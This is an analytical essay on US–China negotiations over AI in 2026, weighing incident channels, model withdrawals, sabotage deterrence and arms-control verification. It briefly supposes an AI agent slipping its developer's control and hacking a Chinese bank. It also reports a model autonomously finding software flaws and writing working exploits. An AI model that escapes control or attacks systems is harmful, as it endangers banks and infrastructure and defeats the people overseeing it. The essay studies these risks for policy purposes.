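The New York meeting was part of the economic negotiations led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in a single sentence. China's commerce ministry later called the discussion the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Being part of these negotiations gives the AI talks regular meetings and senior officials. The same people also bargain over tariffs and rare earths, so either side could offer a concession on one issue to gain something on another.

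After the Washington summit, each government published a short text. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets them side by side. Both say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and both establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They differ mainly in their name for the technology and the timing of the next exchange. The White House text says "by" November, while the text from China's State Council says "in" November, as does Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Neither government's text mentions a limit on training, computing power or model abilities.

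The incident channel is the most concrete result, but the texts leave out most of what it needs to work. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) found it equally unclear what each side would tell the other, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. By mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

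Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent that then breaks into a Chinese bank. A quick warning could stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack by the US government. But the warning would reveal that an American model could defeat the bank's security, and perhaps how. A government that wants to keep its lead secret has a reason to report late, especially if it can decide for itself that the break-in doesn't meet the definition of an incident.

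Even a government that prefers a race to any limit has good reason to want such a channel, because neither side gains from a war that starts by mistake. The channel is therefore consistent with all four patterns and is almost no evidence of how the governments rank a lead against mutual restraint.

Bessent's plans for the dialogue went a little further. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to share best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Like the rules in the Political Declaration, better testing would make a country's own systems safer without limiting what it could build.

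Some observers want to turn the exchange of practices into obligations. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) pointed out that an incident channel only helps after something has gone wrong. Abiri thinks China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, and sees an idea that has become American policy as an obstacle.

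The White House has set narrow limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported. He made no exception for a scheme that would restrain China as much as the United States.

Trump sounded more flexible in Shenzhen, where he and Xi also reached the understanding on human involvement in military action. He told NBC that they both thought some minimum guardrails would be good but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation that held the technology back. These remarks leave room for rules about testing or misuse, but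 little room for a limit on capability.

### American orders to American companies

The US government has nonetheless restrained its own companies. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and let them return on 1 July. An executive order the same month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), although the order disclaims any licence requirement.

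The orders to take the country's best models off the market are evidence that Washington will accept some losses to control frontier models, since a government that cared only about beating China would seem to have no reason to issue them. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales, and its customers learned that a model they relied on could be withdrawn overnight. Foreign customers had particular reason to worry, which damaged the administration's effort to get the world to adopt American AI.

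The withdrawal order and the 30-day review are not evidence that the government will accept less capability. Withdrawing a model does not delete it, and the order did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. A 30-day review before release delays the revenue that pays for research, but it need not delay the research itself. During those 30 days the government can examine an ability that no rival has, and may find uses for it.

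The restrictions might even protect the lead. Chinese developers can learn from American models once they are public, for example by training their own models on the American models' answers. If a follower depends on the leader's methods as heavily as in Gan's example, keeping a model off the market for a month could slow the follower more than the leader. The use of export controls fits this reading, since they exist to keep technology from foreigners.

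It is hard to tell how much each motive mattered, because the administration has refused to release the details of its access framework, as The Information reported in early November. A useful test would be how the government handled a dangerous model that was of little use to China, perhaps because Chinese companies already had something similar. If it still held the model back, it would be acting for safety, but if it released the model quickly, the June orders were probably more about the lead.

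These orders show that the administration is willing to control frontier AI when it makes the decision itself, can reverse it within weeks and need not explain it. It objects, as Kratsios did, to rules that would give another government a say. Its votes on nuclear command systems and its defence of national reviews for autonomous weapons showed the same attitude, so it may have a general preference for keeping control that it applies to each issue.

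### Whether a rival would sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country could not keep a lead in frontier AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country behind in AI would fear a rival's superintelligence, because the rival might use it to disarm or dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it, and then everyone might suffer. The threatened country would therefore act before the rival succeeded. It could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, or attack the power and cooling of its data centres with malware, and as a last resort it could fire missiles at them. Data centres are large and hard to hide, so these threats would be credible, and a country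 that foresaw them would not bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the rivalry between the great powers.

They want governments to make the condition more stable by telling each other which projects they would attack and how far they would go. They also recommend building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and eventually letting rivals inspect the centres.

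In the frontier example, a successful lead is worth 11 to a government and an even race is worth 2. Suppose sabotage leaves the government with −7, because it loses its investment and faces a dangerous crisis. A bid for dominance is then worth 11 − 18*σ*, where *σ* is the probability of sabotage. If *σ* is above one-half, the government does better in an even race. It still prefers that race to a halt, which is worth 0. If the argument is correct, the threat of sabotage can make parity more attractive than seeking a lead, but it does not make either country want mutual restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves accept continued competition and advise the United States to make more of its own chips.

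Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, disputed the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They argued that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack, whereas a saboteur would have to strike first. The saboteur would risk war with a nuclear-armed country to stop research that its owner considers legitimate and that might never work.

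Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also points out that a government has to know when a rival is close to superintelligence. The size of a data centre is a poor guide if better algorithms can produce the same ability with fewer chips, so the government could strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. This uncertainty might still deter a cautious leader, who could not be sure what would provoke a rival to attack. But it would also make an unnecessary attack more likely, so deterrence might work most of the time and still fail catastrophically.

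A historical case also counts against the argument. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) describes how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear weapons sites before its first test. American officials were alarmed by the prospect of a Chinese bomb, knew where important facilities were and faced a much weaker country. But they decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb in October 1964. Covert sabotage is easier to order, but it may only cause delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

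A trailing country's willingness to strike depends on how much harm it expects from being behind. If Fearon is right about the protection nuclear weapons give, China could survive an American lead and would be foolish to start a war over it. But Chinese leaders might take the risk if they expected to lose their nuclear deterrent as a result of that lead. American talk of unchallenged dominance makes that fear more reasonable, regardless of what the technology can do.

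A milder form of the argument does not depend on missiles or superintelligence. China can discourage the United States from seeking a lead by threatening to withhold materials that American industry needs. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back chip restrictions to avoid a blow-up with Beijing. If so, the United States was already giving up some advantage for fear of China's reaction. A threat to withhold rare earths is easier to believe than a threat to attack a data centre because it is much less dangerous to carry out, and China has withheld them before.

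## Whether limits on single uses can be kept apart from frontier capability

Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding had nothing to do with competition. He assumed that the United States and China could limit one use of AI while racing to improve the models behind it. The claim that preferences differ by issue depends on the same assumption. But a single general model can write software for a drone swarm, plan a military operation and help a biologist design an experiment.

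A country can easily limit one use of AI while still advancing frontier capability. For example, it can keep an officer in its launch procedure while it trains a larger model. But such a limit may not prevent a danger that arises from general progress, and a rival may be unable to check the limit without examining the models.

### How a general advance produced a hacking tool

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company gave the model a program's source code, asked it to find a security flaw, and let it experiment. The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security.

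An attacker also needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. Carlini and colleagues asked an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when they repeated the experiment. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit one night and had one by morning.

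Outside tests largely support this account. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks when directed to. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend. The improvement in finding flaws was less clear, because earlier models were already good at it and companies were spending much more on the search than before. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program.

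Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos to do any of this. According to Carlini and colleagues, the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so diplomats negotiating in March 2026 could reasonably have treated automated exploits as a distant problem. A ban on training models to hack would not have stopped Mythos. Diplomats would have had to limit the general abilities, or at least remove so much software security material from the training data that the model also became worse at repairs.

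Anthropic instead limited access to the model, giving it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June it released a version with safeguards against sensitive requests about hacking and biology. Such measures can keep a dangerous ability from criminals, but the ability still exists, and the developer's government may be able to use it. Limits on what the public can do with a model are therefore much easier to separate from frontier capability than limits on what states can do with it.

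The defensive benefits are also hard to share with a rival. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic's programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries but included no Chinese institutions, and that the company refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. A Chinese bank may need the same repairs as an American one, but a model that can find the Chinese bank's flaws can also find the American bank's. The US government can share the repairs without sharing the model, and Chinese users of open-source software get its fixes anyway when the maintainers publish them.

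Mythos may also have been unusually manageable. Lawfare described it as easy to deal with in some ways, because companies such as Mozilla could use a private version to protect their own software. If the next unexpected ability were in biology, defenders could not fix weaknesses in the human immune system in a few weeks.

### What inspectors see besides cheating

Rivals could try to limit particular uses by states as well, if each could check that the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states rarely make such agreements because inspectors would also learn things that an enemy could use. The usual explanation, that states fear cheating, is incomplete in their view, because a state could let inspectors go anywhere at any time. Its rival would then see a violation as soon as it began, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

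In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. Suppose secret arming succeeds in a given period with probability *r*, and the monitor catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded with probability *d*. Let *V* be the most that an agreement can offer the first state for complying, *G* what it would gain by arming successfully, and *k* the cost of trying. If future payoffs count as much as present ones, the state complies when

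[*r* + *d*(1 − *r*)]*V* ≥ *rG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward it can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With invented values of 10 for *V*, 40 for *G* and 1 for *k*, the monitor must catch at least 22% of attempts if secret arming has a 10% chance of success, and at least 63% if the chance is 20%. A faster breakout therefore requires much closer monitoring.

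More openness increases *d*, but it also gives the monitor information that would help it win a war or an arms race. Beyond some point, the monitor would gain more by exploiting this information than by keeping the agreement. If that point were at *d* = 50% in the example, the two states could limit the slower technology but not the faster one.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To confirm that the programmes had ended, the inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons. That office also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and this misunderstanding contributed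 to the 2003 war.

The great powers faced the same difficulty between the world wars. They limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a huge ship over several years. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, since a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Britain refused inspections because it feared exposing how few weapons and supplies it had.

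Careful design can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms themselves. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 relied on narrower inspections. The SS-20, a banned Soviet missile, looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

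These cases show that fear of what inspections would expose can prevent an agreement, but not that it is usually the main obstacle. In Coe and Vaynman's model, arming is only a costly way to gain an advantage over a rival, so a bargain that avoided it could always leave both states better off. Frontier AI also promises economic growth, so governments may prefer developing it to mutual restraint. In that situation, called deadlock, they would refuse limits even if inspections were perfect and exposed nothing else.

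### Technologies that are hard to tell apart

Some technologies make the conflict between openness and security much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily an observer could distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy used each one. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

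| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: states rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: hardly any agreements |

Nuclear inspections work even though the same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. When West Germany negotiated over inspections in 1967, it worried that Soviet inspectors would steal its nuclear industry's secrets, but not that they would learn much about its army.

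Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of the table a "dead zone", and space technology moved into it. In 1967, when satellites had only a few uses, the superpowers could agree not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s, satellites supported both ordinary military operations and commerce, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted any ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

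The two theories explain one success differently. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their long-range missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think it mattered more that the Soviet Union had begun to put its missiles in underground silos while its space rockets grew larger, so missiles and space rockets no longer looked alike. Both changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say which was decisive. If the difference in appearance was decisive, better sensors will do little to help verify limits on AI, because civilian and military programs can run on identical machines.

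Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail because the signs of a system's purpose are hidden in its code, and a state that disclosed the code might expose many other systems. They suggest limiting behaviour instead of capability, but states could then respond to a violation only after it had done damage. That delay might be acceptable for a drone attack on the wrong target, but hardly for a nuclear launch or a pandemic.

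Their forecast is less certain than it sounds. They left out technologies that only support or improve other weapons, because states have had little reason to limit them. AI often plays this role, so the forecast goes beyond the cases they tested. Only five technologies fell into the dead zone, and one of them, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, though nobody can properly verify it.

### Verification on the four issues

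The table applies both theories to the four issues. The breakout times are rough judgements.

| Issue | What an inspector would have to see | What else this would reveal | Time needed to break out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Launch procedures, software and command posts in operation | Weak points in warning and communications | Very short if an automated system is ready |
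| Autonomous weapons | The software on each weapon and how troops use it | How the weapon finds targets and resists jamming | Minutes or hours for a software update |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | Public models, company tests and DNA suppliers' records | Dangerous test questions and customers' research | Immediate once a company publishes a model's weights |
| Frontier capability | Chips, training runs and finished models | Commercial and military secrets, perhaps the model itself | Months or years for a new data centre, less if the chips are already running |

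Nobody can confirm from a distance that a human is part of a launch procedure. A missile looks the same on radar whether a president or a computer ordered its launch. Even an inspector in the command post could confirm only that an officer was on duty that day, not that the system would require the officer's decision in a war. To learn more, the inspector would have to study the links between sensors, leaders and missile crews, which an enemy would want to cut.

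Such knowledge is more dangerous when the arsenal is smaller, because an enemy has fewer weapons to find and destroy. Weisiger made this point about possible crises in South Asia and the Middle East in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*. It probably also applies to China, though less strongly as its arsenal grows.

A weapon's autonomy can likewise be a software setting that is invisible from outside and easy to change after an inspection. Inspectors could ask for the records of real attacks, but the weapon's owner controls those. Inspectors who could read the code might learn how to hide a tank from the weapon. Fujimoto and Benz know of no measurement for AI comparable to counting a warhead's neutrons. Researchers' methods for working out what happens inside neural networks cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

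Foreign testers can check the biological safeguards on a public model, but not those on a model that a government keeps for itself. Nobody can recall published weights, so an agreement would also have to cover testing before release, when the model is still secret.

Frontier capability does not fit neatly into the dead zone. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a category error to apply the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control to AI, which it sees as a general capability that depends on industrial inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. But some of these inputs can be counted. The American chip rule of November 2026 sets a threshold for processing performance, and a large data centre, like a battleship, takes years to build and is hard to hide. Inspectors could count chips without reading anyone's code, but the count would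 not show whether algorithms had improved, or whether the chips were being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

A limit on computing power might be easier to verify than a promise about nuclear launch, yet the United States and China agreed on the promise and have not discussed the limit in public. This suggests that their preferences vary from issue to issue, and not just their trust in each other. If trust were the main difference, we would expect them to start with limits they could check. They may have trusted each other on nuclear launch, but if they did so because each thought the other had its own reasons to keep humans in charge, their trust depended on those preferences.

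### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

If only narrow limits are possible for now, it matters whether they make wider ones more likely. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings after the Beijing summit, wanted American and Chinese experts to meet regularly and exchange methods of testing models and reducing risks, without the two countries trading concessions. They thought red lines and restrictions on release might follow once the two sides had built a minimum of trust. They disagreed with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wanted the talks to aim for some constraints on both countries' AI.

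The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, also wanted faster action. Before the September summit, it argued that AI control mainly needed more time to catch up with AI's abilities, and that the two governments should start creating that time at once. Sceptics of small steps also worry that a modest agreement lets leaders claim success and calms the public while the race continues.

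The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 supports part of each argument. The United States and the Soviet Union had tried to ban all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Together with Britain, they instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect without on-site inspections, and left underground tests legal.

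The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public when traces of it appeared in milk and children's teeth. It did not slow the arms race. President Kennedy promised his military chiefs a vigorous programme of underground tests to win their support, and each superpower carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. With the fallout mostly gone, public pressure for a complete ban faded. Governments did not sign one until 1996, and it has not entered into force.

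Defenders of small steps can point to the treaties that followed the 1963 test ban, on outer space in 1967, the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and long-range missiles in 1972. But the missile freeze failed in 1964 because the Soviet Union rejected the inspections that the Americans wanted. The test ban may have built some trust and given diplomats useful experience, but it did not solve the problem of verification. The superpowers limited their missiles only when they could count them from space.

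The United States and China have a much shorter record. In May 2024, their officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons that November. That statement did not lead to a wider limit on AI in nuclear command, since the United States voted against one a year later and China abstained.

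Mythos did more than the nuclear statement to get the two governments talking again. MacCarthy and Schonander call its announcement the turning point in the effort to restart the talks. The Cuban missile crisis played a similar role before the test ban, though frightening events do not always have this effect. Weisiger doubts that the technical failures and human errors that nearly caused nuclear war made governments much more open to arms control. Mythos may have had more effect because it threatened banks and power grids in both countries, and because everyone heard about it at once.

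The two governments have since reached another agreement. In September 2026, besides the incident channel, they agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported. Analysts in that report thought the summit's working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, although the meeting had produced no major breakthrough. But the United States tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, so better contacts have not slowed the race.

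So far, little evidence suggests that the agreements have satisfied the demand for stronger ones. American companies called for slower development almost two years after the nuclear statement, and the Center for American Progress still wanted much more from the September summit. An agreement that removes a visible danger, as the test ban did, may be more likely to weaken that demand. A rule that stopped AI-assisted attacks on hospitals might do a great deal of good but also make voters less interested in what the laboratories were building next.

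A small agreement is more likely to help if it produces something a larger one would need. The nuclear statement created no tests, definitions or inspection methods. Shared methods for testing models would be more useful, because governments could not set a threshold for dangerous abilities without a way to measure them. MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the talks to aim at such a threshold, but the exchanges they propose could still prepare for one.

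Other writers think the chance of larger agreements depends on events outside the talks. China Books Review's *Before parity* compares China with the Soviet Union and argues that serious negotiations on control must wait until China's AI is about as capable as America's. Vaynman and Volpe accept that parity may be necessary for arms control, but expect it won't be enough for technologies in the dead zone. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's later book finds that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can also create an opportunity for adversaries to reach an agreement.

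As an interim measure, China Books Review suggests a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a model crosses an agreed threshold above the current state of the art. The United States would observe it now, and China would promise to do the same if it took the lead. The rule would deal with surprises like Mythos without limiting what either country could train. Each country could see whether the other had released a model too early, but not whether the other's intelligence services were already using an unreleased one.

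## Whether accepting a limit shows a preference for restraint

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union both signed a ban on biological weapons. President Nixon had ended the American weapons programme in 1969, without waiting for a treaty, while the Soviet government secretly expanded its own after signing. The signatures alone did not show which government wanted to give up the weapons.

The limits on AI that the United States and China have accepted are just as hard to interpret. Each government may value restraint on some issues. It may instead have accepted limits only on things it did not want to do, or chosen its wording to please states that have not yet taken a side. Perhaps neither country has a national ranking of the outcomes, and each one's position depends on which ministry or administration is in charge.

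### What each explanation predicts

A government that really prefers restraint on an issue should keep to a limit even when the limit begins to have drawbacks, at least up to a point. Its successors should usually keep to it too, because an election does not make the technology less dangerous. The government should also welcome a more precise definition of what the limit covers, since a vague one would let its rival keep the weapon.

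A government that accepts a limit only when it gives up nothing useful would at first behave like one that prefers restraint. Once the restricted capability became useful, however, that government would drop the limit or, more quietly, keep the limit's name and narrow its definition.

A government may not want to act for different reasons, though. A general staff may reject automated nuclear launch because automation might start a war by mistake, or merely because the staff has no use for it yet. If the staff fears a mistake, it gives up nothing it wants by accepting a limit, because it already prefers restraint. It would still refuse if automation became cheaper, whereas a staff that had only lacked a use for automation would probably change its mind.

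If governments choose their words to appeal to undecided states, they should sound most willing to accept limits where many states are listening and nothing binding is likely to result. They would have little reason to restrain themselves in secret, which is what the Soviet planners of the Perimeter system did.

If ministries and administrations decide which limits a country accepts, those limits are likely to change with the people in office, and the country may accept and refuse similar rules within a few years. These explanations can also be true at the same time. Diplomats might draft a promise to please other states while generals make sure that it doesn't restrict what they can do.

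### How the limits compare

The table covers commitments that the two governments made to each other or to other states, and the main rules they imposed at home.

| Issue | What each government accepted | What it gave up | Binding? | Can others check it? | Held across administrations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Both: human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | US: nothing known. China: some diplomatic leverage | No | No | US: yes. China: same leader throughout |
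| Autonomous weapons | US: voluntary rules and its own directive. China: a ban on weapons with five characteristics | US: time for reviews and tests. China: no known weapon | Only the US directive, on American forces | Hardly | US: support for voluntary rules faded. China: same leader, narrower offer than in 2016 |
| Biological misuse | Both: the Biological Weapons Convention. US: DNA screening for federally funded buyers. China: registration of listed equipment and agents, and guidance on AI training data | Both: some convenience for researchers | Yes, except the Chinese AI guidance | Public AI models, yes. Weapons programmes, no | The Convention, formally. US screening, in outline |
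| Frontier capability | Both: talks and an incident channel. US: temporary limits on some releases | No capability. US companies: some sales | Only the US orders to companies | There is no joint limit to check | US: the pursuit of a lead held. China: same leader throughout |

Neither government is publicly known to have given up a military capability it wanted. The US government placed the clearest burdens on American researchers and AI companies, without asking China for anything in return. Those burdens are evidence that it will give something up for safety at home, which is different from preferring mutual restraint to a lead over China.

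DNA screening is nevertheless the best evidence of a real preference for restraint. The Biden administration issued screening rules for federally funded buyers in 2024. The Trump administration ordered a revision and eventually published its own version, so a limit that imposes a real but modest burden survived a change of president.

The nuclear promise survived the same change in less favourable conditions. In October 2025 RSIS thought further steps based on the Biden–Xi statement unlikely in the short term. It noted that Trump had skipped the Nuclear Posture Review, in which every administration since 1994 had set out its policy on using nuclear weapons. Yet his administration repeated the promise of human control that year and reached the broader, vaguer understanding in Shenzhen the next. This is evidence against the view that American limits merely reflect who is in office. It does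 not show whether the promise expresses a preference, because an administration can easily keep its predecessor's promise if doing so requires no sacrifice.

Differences between ministries and administrations explain American policy on autonomous weapons better, but only in part. The Biden administration promoted voluntary rules, and the second Trump administration declined to sign similar ones at the A Coruña summit. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists China, Israel and Russia among the other countries that refused. In 2025 the United States also opposed a general resolution on military AI that a UN committee approved by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association. But the Biden administration and both Trump administrations resisted a binding treaty. This resistance has been more consistent than American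 support for voluntary rules, which suggests a fairly stable preference for keeping the weapons.

China offers no comparable test, because Xi Jinping has led it throughout. RSIS suggests that China's policy could still change through its nuclear scientists and engineers, who have argued for restraint in the past, though their influence on decisions has become less certain as Xi has centralised power.

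### Sharper definitions and attentive audiences

Both governments had cited disagreement about definitions as a reason states were not ready for a treaty on autonomous weapons. On 5 September 2026, the Dutch foreign minister announced that the 128 parties to the CCW had agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). If that disagreement had been the US government's main obstacle, the text should have made it more willing to negotiate a treaty, but two months later the US government still wanted a non-binding result.

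China's response is harder to interpret. It was among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol in Geneva that November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a report in *The Guardian*. But a treaty can define autonomous weapons broadly and prohibit only a few of them. China could therefore accept the common definition without conceding anything, while keeping its five characteristics as the threshold for a ban. Its preference would be tested only when states decided what to prohibit.

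China's earlier retreat, from supporting a binding protocol in 2016 to the five characteristics in April 2018, looks more like the narrowing one would expect if the original limit had required China to give up nothing. In June 2017, a Chinese state company flew a swarm of 119 small drones. The timing suggests a connection, but the army was already interested in such weapons. The diplomats may have made the 2016 offer without consulting the officers whose projects it would have threatened, in which case another ministry later corrected the offer and China's preferences had not changed.

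China also voiced its willingness in Geneva when Russia was already stalling the talks. But the year before, China had abstained in the General Assembly, where a majority could pass the resolution. This is roughly what one would expect of a government speaking to an audience. Similarly, American delegates told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week, but the delegates remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

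The desire to please others cannot explain much of the rest. A government trying to win over undecided states would be unlikely to join four others in voting against 166 states. Russia has made even less effort to please others. CIGI quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN meeting in 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

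A wider UN discussion of military AI in Geneva, which the Arms Control Association (2026) reported in July, followed the same pattern as the American and Chinese record. Numerous participants insisted that humans must make decisions about nuclear weapons, but they reached no consensus on measures for military AI. Proposals ranged from a ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill people. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so the nuclear principle wouldn't restrict them, but many of them have armies that might want AI to find targets.

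### Treaties that change little

Research on treaties has run into the same problem. By the early 1990s, several scholars had found that states generally complied with their agreements although hardly anyone punished violations, and concluded that enforcement was not very important. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly choose agreements that are easy to keep.

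They imagined a school board member who counts orchestras' mistakes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in another. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75%, but its orchestras make no more mistakes than the others, so she decides rehearsals are useless. She has not considered that her orchestras may be playing easier music.

Downs and colleagues measured a treaty by its "depth of cooperation", the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what the states would have done, so an analyst has to estimate it from the situation at signing or from the trend before it. The nuclear statement of 2024 had almost no depth by either estimate, because neither government was visibly moving towards automated launch.

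Some celebrated arms control agreements are also weak evidence of a preference for restraint. The American–Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles, but the United States was building none at the time and the Soviet Union could finish those it had begun. The agreement also let both sides add missiles on submarines. The SALT II treaty of 1979 required cuts in launchers and bombers but would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. Better satellites may have made it possible to check these limits, but the limits also required little restraint from either side.

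Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because countries gain more by cheating on them. In an example by Downs and colleagues, two countries would each set a tariff of 100% without a treaty, and each values the next period at 95% of the present one. The threat of two periods of high tariffs after a violation is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5%. Even a threat never to cooperate again can sustain a cut of only about 37%.

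The same reasoning applies to the invented numbers for autonomous weapons, where leading is worth 5, mutual restraint 0 and mutual development −1. If one violation, discovered after a single period, ends restraint for good, that threat deters cheating only when a government values the next period at least five-sixths as much as the present one. If a narrower ban covered weapons whose sole owner would gain only 0.5, and mutual development were still worth −1, one-third would be enough. The narrower ban is easier to keep because a government would gain less by breaking it, which also means that a government gives up less by accepting it.

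Downs and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the great powers' warships, as an example of an ambitious agreement without enforcement. It allowed converted aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Spies could see that a country was building a warship more easily than they could tell how much it weighed.

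### Replies from arms control history

Some treaties have required much more without formal enforcement. The START agreement of 1991 cut the strategic delivery vehicles it covered by about 30% and their warheads by 40%. Downs and colleagues accepted that these cuts were large but doubted that anyone could tell how deep the cooperation was, because the Soviet political system had since disappeared and its past behaviour was a poor guide to what its successor would have done. This makes their argument difficult to refute, since one can explain away almost any deep agreement by saying that a state had come to want it. But if that explanation is correct, the agreement does reflect a preference for restraint.

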